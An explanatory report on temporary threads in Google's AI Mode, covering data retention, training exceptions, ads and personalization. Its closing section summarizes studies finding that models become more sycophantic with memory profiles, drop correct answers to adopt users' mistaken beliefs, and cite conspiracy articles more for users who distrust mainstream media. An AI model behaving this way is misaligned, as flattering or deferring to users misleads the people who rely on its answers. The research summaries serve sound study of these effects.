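# Temporary threads in Google's AI Mode

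## What AI Mode is and what Google records about its use

On 17 November 2026 Google added temporary threads to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. A temporary thread is a conversation that Google does not save to the user's account. It neither uses nor affects personalization, which is Google's use of what it knows about a person to shape answers, recommendations or ads. In *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search*, Google suggested using one to plan a surprise gift or to look up something the user would not want to see again in history or recommendations. Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, signed the announcement, according to Infobae's *Cómo hacer búsquedas en el Modo IA de Google sin que queden* (2026).

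Temporary threads are an exception to AI Mode's default, so this section explains what AI Mode does with a question and what Google normally keeps afterwards.

### How AI Mode answers a question

AI Mode answers questions in prose with links, whereas a conventional search engine returns a ranked list of web pages. The user types or speaks a question, or uploads an image or a PDF, and can then ask follow-up questions. A thread is one such conversation, from the first question to the last follow-up.

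AI Mode answers questions with a model from Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The model first turns the question into a set of related searches and runs them all at once, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's documentation, reported by the online marketing trade publication PPC Land, the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" becomes separate searches on choosing a herbicide, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them. Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, has said that a single request can involve tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches. Google's ranking systems then fetch pages for these searches, and the model writes one answer from them instead of relying only on its training. This step is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. According to Google, AI Mode shows a set of links instead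 when its systems' confidence in a generated answer is too low.

Outsiders know only the outline of this process. Experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode fetches pages through FastSearch, a faster and less thorough retrieval system revealed in US antitrust filings, but Google has not confirmed this. AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0 in March 2025 and used several other models before adopting Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Google ajoute un mode privé à sa recherche IA*.

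### AI Overviews and the Gemini app

Two other Google products are easy to confuse with AI Mode. One is AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear at the top of the ordinary results page for some searches, without the user asking for them. AI Mode has its own tab, which the user chooses to open, and it normally answers in generated prose. The two can give different answers and links for the same question because Google may use different models and techniques for them.

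AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming less separate. A person reading an AI Overview can continue straight into AI Mode, and in July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined the two into one search experience. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* reports that by October he was also including traditional search results in that description. When someone moves from an AI Overview into AI Mode, Google may save two entries in that person's records, one for the original query and one for the move.

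The Gemini app is a standalone assistant with its own privacy settings. Fox describes Search as anchored to the web and the app to the user's ongoing tasks. The app's version of a temporary thread, called Temporary Chat, is older than the one in AI Mode.

### How many people use it

Shivani Mohan, Google's vice president for data science and user research, reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (2026) that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly active users worldwide by May 2026, a year after its US launch. The company's latest count, for June, was also "more than 1 billion", according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users that month, and Google has not disclosed how many people use both.

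Datos, which records the browsing of a large panel of desktop users, reports figures that look almost impossible to reconcile with Google's. PPC Land reported that AI Mode accounted for 0.16% of desktop web visits in the United States in March 2026. For the second quarter, Search Engine Journal gives 0.13% in the United States and 0.29% in the European Union and the United Kingdom. US desktop use had therefore levelled off or slipped, while European use had kept growing.

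Both figures can be right because Google counts monthly users, while Datos measures the share of desktop visits. The Datos percentage covers visits to all sites, including email, banking and video, though it is sometimes quoted as a share of searches. All AI tools together, including ChatGPT, make up less than 2% of those visits. If a person makes a thousand desktop visits in a month and one is to AI Mode, Google counts one monthly user, the same as for somebody who opens AI Mode every hour. In the Datos data, that visit is 0.1% of the person's browsing. Datos also leaves out phones, and Rand Fishkin, who produces the report with Datos, estimates that it therefore misses two-thirds of all searches.

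Other counts also suggest that AI Mode has a very wide audience of mostly occasional users. PPC Land reported more than 75 million daily users in February 2026, a small fraction of the billion monthly users Google counted in May, even allowing for three months of fast growth. Similarweb, another measurement firm, recorded a rise in visits from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026, as Mail.ru reported in *Доля «Режима ИИ» в Google достигла почти половины запросов*. Google's count of users for May is more than three times Similarweb's count of visits, so the two cannot be measuring the same activity. Similarweb may see only part of the traffic, or Google may count people whose use of AI Mode Similarweb would not call a visit.

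The content of AI Mode queries matters more for privacy than the number of users. The average query is three times as long as a traditional one, according to Mohan, and more than one search in six uses voice or images. Search Engine Journal noted in *Google Data Shows AI Search Users Moved Past Keywords, Your Content Hasn't* that "I" is the third most common opening word. In one of Google's own examples, a user says they hate cardio and asks for an exercise routine without it. A keyword search for workouts would have given Google less information about the person, and follow-up questions tend to add more.

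### Ads in AI Mode

Google formally introduced shopping ads in AI Mode in February 2026 and announced more formats in May, including a conversational agent that answers a prospective customer's questions with content from the advertiser's site. In October the company extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, and began showing them on follow-up questions in the United States, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. An ad can therefore now appear partway through a US thread, when the user may already have shared a lot of information.

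Some of these ads include a short text that Gemini writes from the user's query, the AI answer and public sources such as the advertiser's website. The advertiser cannot edit or decline this text. An ad's wording can therefore depend on what the user has just asked, regardless of what Google has stored about that user.

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said lower earnings from AI Mode were one of three reasons search revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026. Google planned to bring ads in AI Mode to more countries, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, before the end of the year.

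### What an ordinary thread leaves in the account

A person who is signed in to a Google account and has not turned history off leaves a fairly full record. The setting that controls it is Search Services History, which Google began introducing in June 2026. Accounts that Google has not yet moved over still use the older and broader Web and App Activity. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists what the record can include:

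- the user's questions and the generated answers
- images the user uploads, and recordings and transcripts of voice searches
- results the user views and ads the user clicks
- information from sites the user visits through AI Mode in the Chrome browser or in Google's iPhone search app
- data from apps the user has connected to Search
- the language, the type of device, whether the user came through a browser or an app, and a location based on the device's general area and its internet address

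An additional checkbox controls whether Google saves images, files, audio and video. Google offers the list as examples and does not mention the searches the model generates during fan-out, so it is unclear whether Google keeps them with the thread.

On a shared device, or in a browser signed in to more than one account, one person's history may also include another person's questions. The surprise gift in Google's announcement is a mild case of the same problem, because anyone who uses the family computer may come across the thread.

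To find an old thread, the user opens AI Mode and selects the history icon on the left. Selecting a thread reopens it so the user can continue the conversation. AI Mode still works with history off, but the user cannot resume old threads this way. AI Mode activity also appears in My Activity, where Google lists what an account has saved, and Google's autocomplete can suggest past searches when the user starts typing a new one.

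Users can delete one thread or all of them from the AI Mode list, but deleted items may stay visible in My Activity for up to 24 hours, and a copy may remain in Search history. Google's general help page on AI Mode mentions the remaining copy only for searches that began with AI Overview, while Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome* mentions it for any search deleted from the AI Mode list. To confirm that a thread is gone, a user would need to check both My Activity and Search history.

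If the user deletes nothing, Google keeps the history for as long as the user's auto-delete setting allows, which can be indefinitely. Google uses the history to personalize recommendations and ads, subject to the user's other settings, to measure how ad campaigns perform, and to train generative AI models. Human reviewers, some from outside contractors, may read questions and answers, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google says it disconnects this material from the account before training or outside review and runs filters meant to remove identifying and sensitive information. It keeps the data it uses for training for up to four years.

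### Five meanings of "private"

A saved thread thus has several uses and sits in several places, and a promise of privacy may cover some of them without covering the rest. "Private" can mean any of the following:

1. Hidden from the user's own history. Nobody who opens the account, the user included, finds the thread among its past activity.
2. Unused for personalization. Google does not draw on the thread when it later chooses answers, recommendations or ads for that person.
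3. Unused for model training. Google does not use the thread to build or improve AI models.
4. Deleted from the company's servers. Google holds no copy, visible or otherwise.
5. Never linked to the person. At no point did Google hold a record that tied the thread to someone it could identify.

Hiding a thread and keeping it out of personalization are independent of each other, because Google controls history and personalization separately. A user can keep a full history and still turn off personalized recommendations, and personalized ads have their own control. A person who is signed out has no account history, but Google may still use recent search activity to customize search results and ads unless the person turns that off.

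Google treats training separately from saving history. It can save history from school and university accounts as usual, but says it does not train generative models on it. An ordinary user who turns history off has the same exclusion for future activity, except for feedback. If someone presses the thumbs-down button under an answer and submits the form, Google gets the latest query and its results, and may train on what it receives.

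Deletion from the servers is harder for a user to confirm, because the user sees only the account. Deleting a thread removes it from every list the user can open. But if Google has already copied the thread into its training data and disconnected the copy from the account, nothing in Google's description indicates that this also deletes the copy, which may last up to four years.

That copy was linked to an account before it was "disconnected", so Google knew whose thread it was until then. Removing the account name does not remove what the person wrote, and a long question about an illness, an employer and a home town may still identify its author. Google uses filters to remove such details, but says only that they remove "a broad range" of them. Even with history off, Google collects some data that it does not associate with an account, and these records may still carry other identifiers,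 such as the device's internet address.

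## How a temporary thread works and what remains after it closes

The first public sign of temporary threads came three days before Google announced them. On 14 November 2026, Gagan Ghotra posted a screenshot on X of a new option at the top right of AI Mode, a pencil icon labelled "start temporary thread". The screenshot also showed a temporary thread's opening screen, with the greeting "Welcome, stranger". Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, reported that only some people could see the option. Ghotra could not tell whether Google was still testing it or had begun to release it.

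Google's announcement followed on Tuesday 17 November and described a worldwide rollout in every language AI Mode supports. But on 18 November Masahide Omura reported, in HelenTech's *Google 検索の AI モード、履歴に残さず質問できる「一時的なスレッド」を展開* (2026), that the option was still missing from both a personal account and a Google Workspace account, the type organizations use. Because the personal account lacked it too, his report does not show whether Google treats Workspace accounts differently.

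Keverenge (2026), in *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved*, wrote that Google had spent much of the year personalizing AI Mode. Earlier in 2026, the company had added Personal Intelligence, which uses a person's own data, such as Gmail and Google Photos, to tailor answers. Keverenge's publication, Android Authority, had also found signs that Google was working on a way to pin AI Mode conversations for easy return. Temporary threads are for conversations that a user doesn't want personalized or saved.

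### Browsers and the Google app

Google announced the feature for desktop and mobile browsers. It did not mention the Google app, its search app for phones, which can also open AI Mode. Keverenge, Infobae and Business Today also refer to browsers. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, writes only that the feature is coming to desktop and mobile, which could include the app.

The shorter wording is probably a loose paraphrase, since Punto Informatico attributes it to Google and does not describe anyone using the feature in the app. So the app was probably not part of the launch, though Google has not ruled out adding it later. Many people search on their phones through the app. If they open AI Mode there and see no icon for temporary threads, they are in an ordinary thread, which Google saves unless they have turned history off. They can open AI Mode in the phone's browser instead.

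### Starting and closing a thread

To start a temporary thread, the user opens AI Mode in a browser and selects the icon in the upper-right corner, which has the same design as the Temporary Chat icon in the Gemini app. The user can then type a question into the "Ask anything" bar, add images or files from a menu, or ask aloud with the microphone, and can ask follow-up questions. To finish, the user selects the close button in the same corner and returns to ordinary AI Mode.

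Choosing a temporary thread affects only that conversation and doesn't change the user's account settings. This makes the feature quick to use, but the user has to choose it each time. After they close the thread, their next question goes into their history as usual.

Opening a temporary thread also doesn't remove earlier questions from the user's search history. They stay there until the user deletes them. Punto Informatico gives the example of someone who realizes well into a conversation in AI Mode that the topic is too personal for their history. That person can switch to a temporary thread, but it starts blank, according to Infobae, so they have to explain the situation again. None of the launch reports mentions a way to turn an existing thread into a temporary one.

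According to Clubic, a user who closes a temporary thread cannot reopen it from AI Mode's history or the wider Google history, even within a minute. Anyone who wants to keep an answer has to copy it somewhere else before closing the thread, and the copy's privacy then depends on where they save it.

### Functions that are unavailable

Infobae lists several things that a user cannot do in a temporary thread:

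- use connected apps, such as Gmail, or other services that depend on the Google account
- get personalized answers, or save information that would personalize later ones
- share the thread or a single answer
- generate images

Connected apps and personalized answers require the user's account, so a thread detached from the account cannot offer them. Sharing is probably unavailable because a temporary thread never appears in the AI Mode history, where Google tells users to manage and delete their public links. The user would have no obvious way to find the link again and delete it. A public link would also require Google to keep the shared answer for as long as the link worked.

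The lack of image generation is harder to explain, because users can still upload images. The launch reports give no reason. One possibility, though only a guess, is an age check. In April 2026, Google offered advanced image generation in AI Mode to people aged 18 and over, through a model that required them to be signed in to a personal account. If a similar rule still applies, Google may be unable to check a user's age in a session detached from their account.

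A user who needs one of these functions can use an ordinary thread and delete it afterwards, though any copy Google has already made for training may remain.

### "It's gone" and the 24-hour period

Google wrote in its announcement, "Once you close the thread, it's gone." According to Infobae and Clubic, the help page for the feature specifies that Google does not save temporary threads to the account and that they disappear after 24 hours.

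When a user closes a temporary thread, they lose access immediately, but Google still has the conversation on its servers. Clubic states that Google keeps it for 24 hours. The announcement describes only what the user sees. Keverenge's wording, that the conversation "disappears from your view", is more accurate than "gone".

Neither Infobae nor Clubic says when the 24 hours begin. If a user asks a first question at noon and closes the thread at 3 p.m., Google's copy would last until noon the next day if the count starts with the question, or until 3 p.m. the next day if it starts at closing. It is also unclear what happens to a thread the user never closes, such as one in a forgotten browser tab.

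The word "disappear" is also vague, because the two reports do not say whether the 24-hour limit covers system logs and backups. Large online services usually keep these separately from the data that users see, and often for longer.

Google needs a copy of the thread while it is open because the model has to receive the earlier questions and answers to respond to a follow-up. Safety is a plausible reason for keeping the copy after the thread closes, since Gerke reports in *Gemini-Chats* that it was the main reason Google gave for keeping the Gemini app's temporary chats for about two months.

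Once a temporary thread closes, a relative who uses the same account can no longer reach it. The conversation is still exposed to a legal demand to Google or a security breach there during the hours before Google deletes it. The user apparently cannot shorten that period, because there is no entry in the history to delete. An ordinary thread gives its owner more control in this respect, though it exposes much more in others.

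### When Google may use a thread for training

Infobae and Clubic report that Google does not use temporary threads to train its generative AI models unless the user sends feedback or Google needs the thread for safety reasons.

In an ordinary thread, the feedback form behind the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons sends Google the latest query and its results. If the form works the same way in a temporary thread, a user who submits feedback sends Google part of a conversation they chose not to save. Infobae and Clubic do not mention whether Google also receives the rest of the thread, or how long it keeps what it receives.

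The safety exception is harder to assess because neither outlet gives an example of it. Google says it uses saved search history to detect fraud and abuse, and that human reviewers look for violations of its terms of service, including its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI. It may make similar checks on temporary threads. A user can avoid the feedback exception by never rating an answer, but apparently cannot find out whether Google has applied the safety exception to a particular thread.

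This promise may be slightly weaker than the one Google makes to people who turn Search Services History off. Google says it will not train on their future activity, and the only exception it names is feedback. Infobae and Clubic describe the help page in Spanish and French, so the difference could come from paraphrase. But both include the safety exception, so neither outlet is likely to have added it by mistake.

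Anything Google uses for training probably has to be kept in some form for longer than the 24 hours. The reports do not say whether the four-year limit for training data from saved history also applies to material from temporary threads.

### Data outside the account

A temporary thread also produces data that Google does not associate with the user's account. Infobae reports that Google collects this data to keep its services working and secure, and Clubic adds that Google uses it to support its business activities. Google's page on search history has almost the same wording about people who turn history off. It lists "to support business operations" among the purposes but does not define the phrase.

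This category could be narrow or broad. Google must at least receive the internet address and browser details that come with any request to a website. It may also keep the text of the question in these records, which matters more because the user's words could then remain on Google's servers after the thread has disappeared. Infobae and Clubic list no types of data and no retention period, so their accounts don't show whether Google keeps the text.

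### Whether temporary threads affect ads

Clubic found that Google's documentation does not specify whether the company uses this data to target ads, but Chip.pl's *Koniec z przełączaniem się w tryb incognito przy jednym pytaniu* (2026) says that a temporary thread has no effect on the ads a user sees later. Google's announcement does not mention ads. It says only that the thread will not "affect future personalization" and that a topic will not resurface in history or recommendations.

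Chip.pl may have assumed that personalization includes advertising, which is reasonable because Google's page on search history mentions personalized recommendations and ads together. But the two have separate controls, so a promise about one may not cover the other. Infobae's summary of the help page does not address ad targeting either, and the question remains open.

A temporary thread adds nothing to the account's saved history, so ads based on that history are the least likely problem. If the session is as detached as Google claims, a question about engagement rings should not lead to jewellery ads through the saved history.

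Google could still show ads inside a temporary thread, because those ads can depend on the current question alone. None of the launch reports describes temporary threads as ad-free. These ads would not break any promise Google has made, though they might surprise a user who expected a private session.

Google can also tailor ads without an account, and may do so for people who are signed out, so it has a way to connect a search with a later ad in the same browser. Only Google can say whether data from temporary threads enters that system, which is the most important part of Clubic's question.

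### An example: searching for a surprise gift

Suppose Ana wants a birthday present for her partner, Luis, who repairs old radios. They share a computer and use the same browser, which is signed in to Ana's Google account. Ana opens a temporary thread, asks for ideas, and uploads a photo of Luis's workbench so that AI Mode can suggest tools he does not have. She opens a shop's page from one of the answers. She gives another answer a thumbs-up and submits the feedback form, then closes the thread.

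The table shows what each party may hold as a result of each step. The entries for Google are based on its own description of the feature, where one exists.

| Step | Google account | Google's servers | Browser | Shop and its analytics service | Network operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for ideas | Nothing | The question and answer, and data not associated with the account | Possibly the address of the AI Mode page | Nothing | A connection to Google, with its time |
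| Upload a photo | Nothing | The photo | Possibly nothing new; the original file stays on the computer | Nothing | A larger transfer to Google |
| Open a shop's page | Nothing from the thread, but possibly the visit if the browser syncs its history | Possibly the click, and data about the visit if the shop uses Google Analytics | The address and title of the page, and the shop's cookies | The page Ana viewed, the time, her internet address and her type of device | A connection to the shop, usually with the shop's domain name |
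| Rate an answer | Nothing, as far as the reports show | The rating, the latest question and its results | Possibly nothing new | Nothing | Another connection to Google |
| Close the thread | Nothing | The thread for up to 24 hours, and the feedback for an unknown period | The visit to the shop | Its record of the visit | Its earlier connection records |

Ana's browser may keep a record of her question even if her account does not. Google warns that a device may keep its own search history. The address of an ordinary Google results page contains the search terms, so browsers normally record them. The launch reports do not cover whether the address of a temporary thread also contains the question, but Ana can check by looking at the address bar and the browser's history.

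Ana's photo could reveal more than she intended, such as an address on a parcel at the back of the workbench. The reports mention no separate rule for uploads, so the photo presumably lasts as long as the thread. Google's *Use AI to search & ask about your tabs*, which covers AI Mode in Chrome, says that screenshots and captures of PDFs stay available during the session and that Google does not save them. It isn't safe to assume that the same rule applies to Ana's photo.

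Once Ana follows the link to the shop, she has left the temporary thread. Infobae reports that the site and the services it uses, such as Google Analytics, collect data about the visit as they would in any other browsing. Google runs Google Analytics, which measures traffic for website owners, so Google can receive information about Ana's shopping through the shop even though it keeps her conversation out of her account. If Ana signs in to the shop, the shop can also identify her.

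Ana's visit to the shop's site can also lead to ads for the gift. Many shops use advertising services that recognize a browser after a visit and show it the same products on other sites. These ads would come from the visit, so Luis could still see one for a soldering iron even if Google kept every promise about the thread. Chip.pl tells readers they needn't worry about a topic coming back as ads, which is too optimistic for anyone who opens a shop's page.

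If the feedback form sends Ana's latest question, as it does in ordinary AI Mode, what she reveals by rating a response could depend on what she asked last. "Which of these is best for a beginner?" would reveal very little, but a question describing Luis, his hobby and his fortieth birthday would send Google all of those details, which it may use for training. She could avoid this by not rating anything.

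The network operator may be an internet provider, an employer or whoever runs the household's Wi-Fi. Google and most shops encrypt their traffic, so the operator normally cannot read Ana's question or see her photo. It can usually see that her computer connected to Google and then to a particular shop. If the shop sells only radio parts, its name nearly reveals the gift. An employer with monitoring software on the computer may see much more. A temporary thread changes none of this, because it affects only how Google handles the conversation.

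When Luis next uses the computer, he will not find the conversation in AI Mode's history. But if he starts typing an address, the browser may suggest the shop, which is how Clubic imagines the surprise being spoiled. Ana can prevent this by deleting the visit from the browser's history or by opening the shop in Chrome's Incognito mode, which does not keep a local history.

Buying the present would create more records. The shop would probably email Ana a confirmation. If that email arrives in Gmail and she has connected Gmail to Search, AI Mode could draw on it in a later ordinary thread, even though the temporary thread had worked as Google described.

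### Press assessments

Journalists generally found the feature useful but unoriginal. Punto Informatico called Google a latecomer, since many chatbots, including Google's own Gemini, already had temporary chats. It thought the most interesting benefit was keeping passing questions from shaping a person's profile. In its example, someone asks once how to treat a bamboo plant, and Google assumes they are a gardener for the next three months. A temporary thread suits this person well, because the question isn't secret and the copy kept for 24 hours does no harm to someone who only wants to avoid irrelevant recommendations.

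Chip.pl valued the feature mainly for convenience. It notes that Incognito mode already helps people avoid the unwanted suggestions that follow a search, but requires them to open a new window, whereas a temporary thread takes one click inside AI Mode. Both options help avoid Google's suggestions, but only Incognito also keeps the search out of the browser's own history.

Clubic was the most reserved, concluding that the feature mainly protects users from their own traces and from personalization, and offers little protection from anyone else who might be watching. It also linked the launch to a wider dispute over Google's decision to put AI at the centre of search, which has annoyed some users and which the rival search engine DuckDuckGo has tried to benefit from. Clubic saw temporary threads as a welcome but limited attempt to win trust amid that dispute.

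Clubic's judgement fits the available evidence best, though like the other assessments it relies on Google's description of the feature. None of these reports includes a test of whether a temporary thread influences later answers or ads. Outsiders could test this by asking about an unusual product in a temporary thread on one account, not asking about it on a second account, and comparing what Google shows each account over the following weeks. They could not check the 24-hour limit this way, because a copy that Google kept but never used would have no visible effect.

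## How AI Mode personalizes answers and what a temporary thread leaves out

In September 2025 Google began showing a notice in AI Mode that restaurant recommendations drew on the user's activity in Search and Maps (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Mode Disclaimer*, 2025). By November 2026 an answer could also draw on the user's email and photos. A temporary thread leaves this material out, so its answers depend much more on what the user types.

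### The growth of Personal Intelligence

Most of this change came through Personal Intelligence. Google brought it to AI Mode on 22 January 2026, about a week after adding it to the Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *Google Search now knows what you did last summer, thanks to Gmail* (2026). It began as an experiment for US subscribers to AI Pro ($19.99 a month) and AI Ultra ($249.99 a month), who could choose to connect Gmail and Google Photos.

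Help Net Security's *Google ties AI Search to Gmail and Photos, raising new privacy questions* (2026) pointed out that Google had not committed to stopping at Gmail and Photos. It also asked how much real choice people would have once they came to expect personalized search.

On 17 March, Google opened Personal Intelligence to all free users in the United States (SiliconANGLE, *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool*, 2026). In May, it announced an expansion to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). In July, it introduced links to the grocery service Instacart, the design service Canva and its own YouTube Music, for US users only (Mistry and Araújo, *Connect more of your apps to Search*, 2026). On 23 November, six days after the launch of temporary threads, it announced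 connections to Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app (Stein, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, 2026).

Connecting an app is still optional, but someone who connected Gmail to help plan trips may not want it to influence the answer to a question about a rash. A temporary thread lets them keep Gmail out of that one conversation without disconnecting it.

### What can enter an answer

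According to Android Authority, AI Mode uses a method called context packing, in which Google's system picks out the most relevant emails or photos and sends only those to the model.

The table lists the main kinds of personal information and the permission each one needs. The conditions for Gmail and Photos come from a help page that Google wrote when only US subscribers had the feature, so some details may have changed.

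| Information | Example of its use | What the user has to allow | In a temporary thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past searches and AI Mode threads | Explaining physics through tennis to a tennis fan | Saved history and personalized recommendations | Not used |
| Profile details, such as age and home address | Fitting recommendations to the person | Personalized recommendations | Not used |
| Gmail | Finding a hotel booking or past purchases | A connection to Google Workspace, and a Gmail setting that shares data with other Google products | Not available |
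| Google Photos | Suggesting an ice cream parlour to a family with many ice-cream selfies | A connection to Google Photos, which some regions lack | Not available |
| Linked apps, such as Instacart | Filling a grocery cart | A link between the app's account and the Google account | Not available |

A user who connects Gmail or Photos to AI Mode lets all of Google's Search services access it, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Someone who only wants better restaurant tips in AI Mode still has to accept this wider permission.

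Linked apps mainly carry out tasks. As PPC Land (2026) explains, a user can ask for a cart of healthy snacks for eight adults, and AI Mode assembles it in Instacart, where the user checks out. Google may send the next grocery request to the app the user chose last time, which is a small form of personalization. Linking also shares some Google account data with the other company. A user can stop the sharing by deleting the link in the account settings, but opening a temporary thread does not remove the link.

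### Training on connected data

In January, Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* said that AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google said the training uses limited information, such as the user's prompts and the model's responses.

According to the help page, when AI Mode uses an email, file or photo to answer a question, it may produce a summary, excerpt or inference from it, and Google trains its generative models on these. If the email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. The promise not to train directly on the inbox therefore gives little protection to a two-line booking confirmation once AI Mode has used it in an answer.

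Human reviewers also see some of this material, including excerpts from emails and files. They normally view photos in a user's library only in cases of abuse or when the user submits feedback. Google describes safeguards similar to those for saved history, with an exception for dealing with abuse or harm.

Google advises users not to connect apps that contain confidential information they would not want Google to use for training or show to a reviewer. Few people could follow this advice strictly, because an ordinary inbox is likely to contain messages from a doctor, a bank or an employer. It also contains messages from people who had no say in whether the inbox was connected.

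After a user disconnects Gmail, material from earlier answers can remain in their search history, and Google can still train on it until they delete it there. A temporary thread avoids this problem because it cannot use connected apps.

### An example: choosing a coat for a trip

The following hypothetical example builds on one from Google's January announcement, in which a user needs a coat for a trip and AI Mode finds the destination and dates in a flight confirmation.

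Suppose Maya has connected Gmail and asks in an ordinary thread, "Which coat should I buy for my trip?" AI Mode can find her flight to Chicago in March and check her past purchases for brands she prefers. It can then suggest windproof coats in a style she tends to buy, even though she didn't mention the city or the weather.

In a temporary thread, AI Mode gets the same eight words but has no destination, date or record of Maya's taste, so it can only offer general advice or ask for details. To get a comparable answer, she has to write something like "I'm spending four days in Chicago in mid-March and will be outside a lot. I want a plain, windproof coat that also looks fine at dinner, for under $250." If she forgets to mention that she already owns a heavy parka, AI Mode may recommend another one.

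Maya has to type more, but she knows exactly what the answer is based on. Her inbox could mislead AI Mode if, for example, she booked the Chicago flight for her sister or bought her last three coats as presents. Google admits that its systems may connect unrelated topics or miss the context, and Android Authority adds that they may misunderstand personal relationships. Stein's November announcement describes a "Personalization" icon that shows which context AI Mode used, which should make such mistakes easier to spot in an ordinary thread.

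Personalization may also narrow a shopper's choices. Stein said that when he tested AI Mode, it used his recent purchase of sneakers to suggest another style from the same brand, which he bought immediately. He was happy with the suggestion, but it favoured a company he already bought from. In a temporary thread, brands Maya has bought before have no such advantage unless she names them.

Google can end up with details of Maya's plans from either kind of thread. Her temporary question contains more of them than her ordinary question, and Google holds it for up to 24 hours. But the ordinary answer would probably mention Chicago and March too, and Google would save it in her history, possibly for years.

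### What can still shape a temporary answer

Google says that past preferences do not inform the answers in a temporary thread. Other information about the user's situation still can.

According to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, Search still uses a person's current location, language, device type and recent searches when they turn off personalized recommendations. Google describes this as current context, not personalization. The list applies to the account setting, and Google has not said whether all of it applies to temporary threads.

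Location and language very probably still affect answers in a temporary thread. Google can estimate a user's location from the IP address sent with every request, and it needs a location to answer a question about coat shops "near me". People who ask the same question in temporary threads in Boston and Madrid may therefore get different shops, prices and links.

It is less clear whether temporary threads use recent searches. Infobae, citing the help page, reports that temporary answers do not draw on past activity, which seems to rule out recent searches. But Google might mean only activity saved in the account, since it can also use recent searches to customize results for people who are signed out. A user could check by searching for several cars, opening a temporary thread and asking how fast a jaguar is. If the answers kept describing the car, but answers in a browser with no recent car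 searches described the animal, recent searches would be the likely reason.

Earlier messages in a temporary thread affect later answers in that thread. If a user mentions in the first message that she is a nurse, a later answer about shoes may assume she works long shifts on her feet. She has to open a new temporary thread to get an answer without that assumption.

### How personal context changes a model's answers

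Conventional search results differed only modestly between users. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2013 audit by Hannak and colleagues in which about 11.7% of Google results differed, mainly because of location and whether the person was signed in. Age and gender had no substantial effect. Personal information can change a language model's answers much more, because the model writes the answer as well as choosing the sources. Several recent studies have measured this effect, but none tested AI Mode.

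The study closest to ordinary use of a Google product involved the Gemini app. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 Gemini users and 400 ChatGPT users to put the same 13 questions to their own signed-in accounts. They then put the questions to the same models without accounts or memory. The users received more varied answers. When the question asked for recommended companies, for example, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from the models without memory, but in only 35% of the answers users received. The study did not measure whether users found the varied recommendations more useful. Some of the variety may have come from other features of the two apps.

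Agreement with the user can do more harm than variety in a list of companies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. Thirty-eight US students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

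Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model wrote from those conversations. The table gives the share of sycophantic responses without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | Without context | With full conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
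| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The large increase for Google's model is not an estimate for AI Mode, because the researchers could not test companies' own memory features and built a simple one instead, and AI Mode now runs on a much newer model. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, so the effect is not inevitable. Personal information also does not explain all of the effect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 points more sycophantic after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the memory profile mattered more than the facts in the profile.

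Memory can also make answers less accurate. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often the model abandoned an answer it had previously got right and adopted the user's mistake. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time with Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short extracts. On science questions, the rate rose less, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

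The researchers mainly blame the extraction, because a short note may record what the user believed but leave out the assistant's objection. Memory pulled the models towards the user's view whether or not it was correct, so it can also help. When the user was right, accurate memories corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions.

Personal context can also affect which websites AI Mode cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. In 3,000 trials, the models received the same ten search results for each question but different one- or two-sentence memories about the user.

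A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. Identifying the user as a Republican shifted the citations to the right by roughly one source in every five answers. Identifying the user as a Democrat had no significant effect, perhaps because the models already favoured left-leaning sources. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered.

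The most worrying result came from a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. A citation does not always mean that a model endorses the source.

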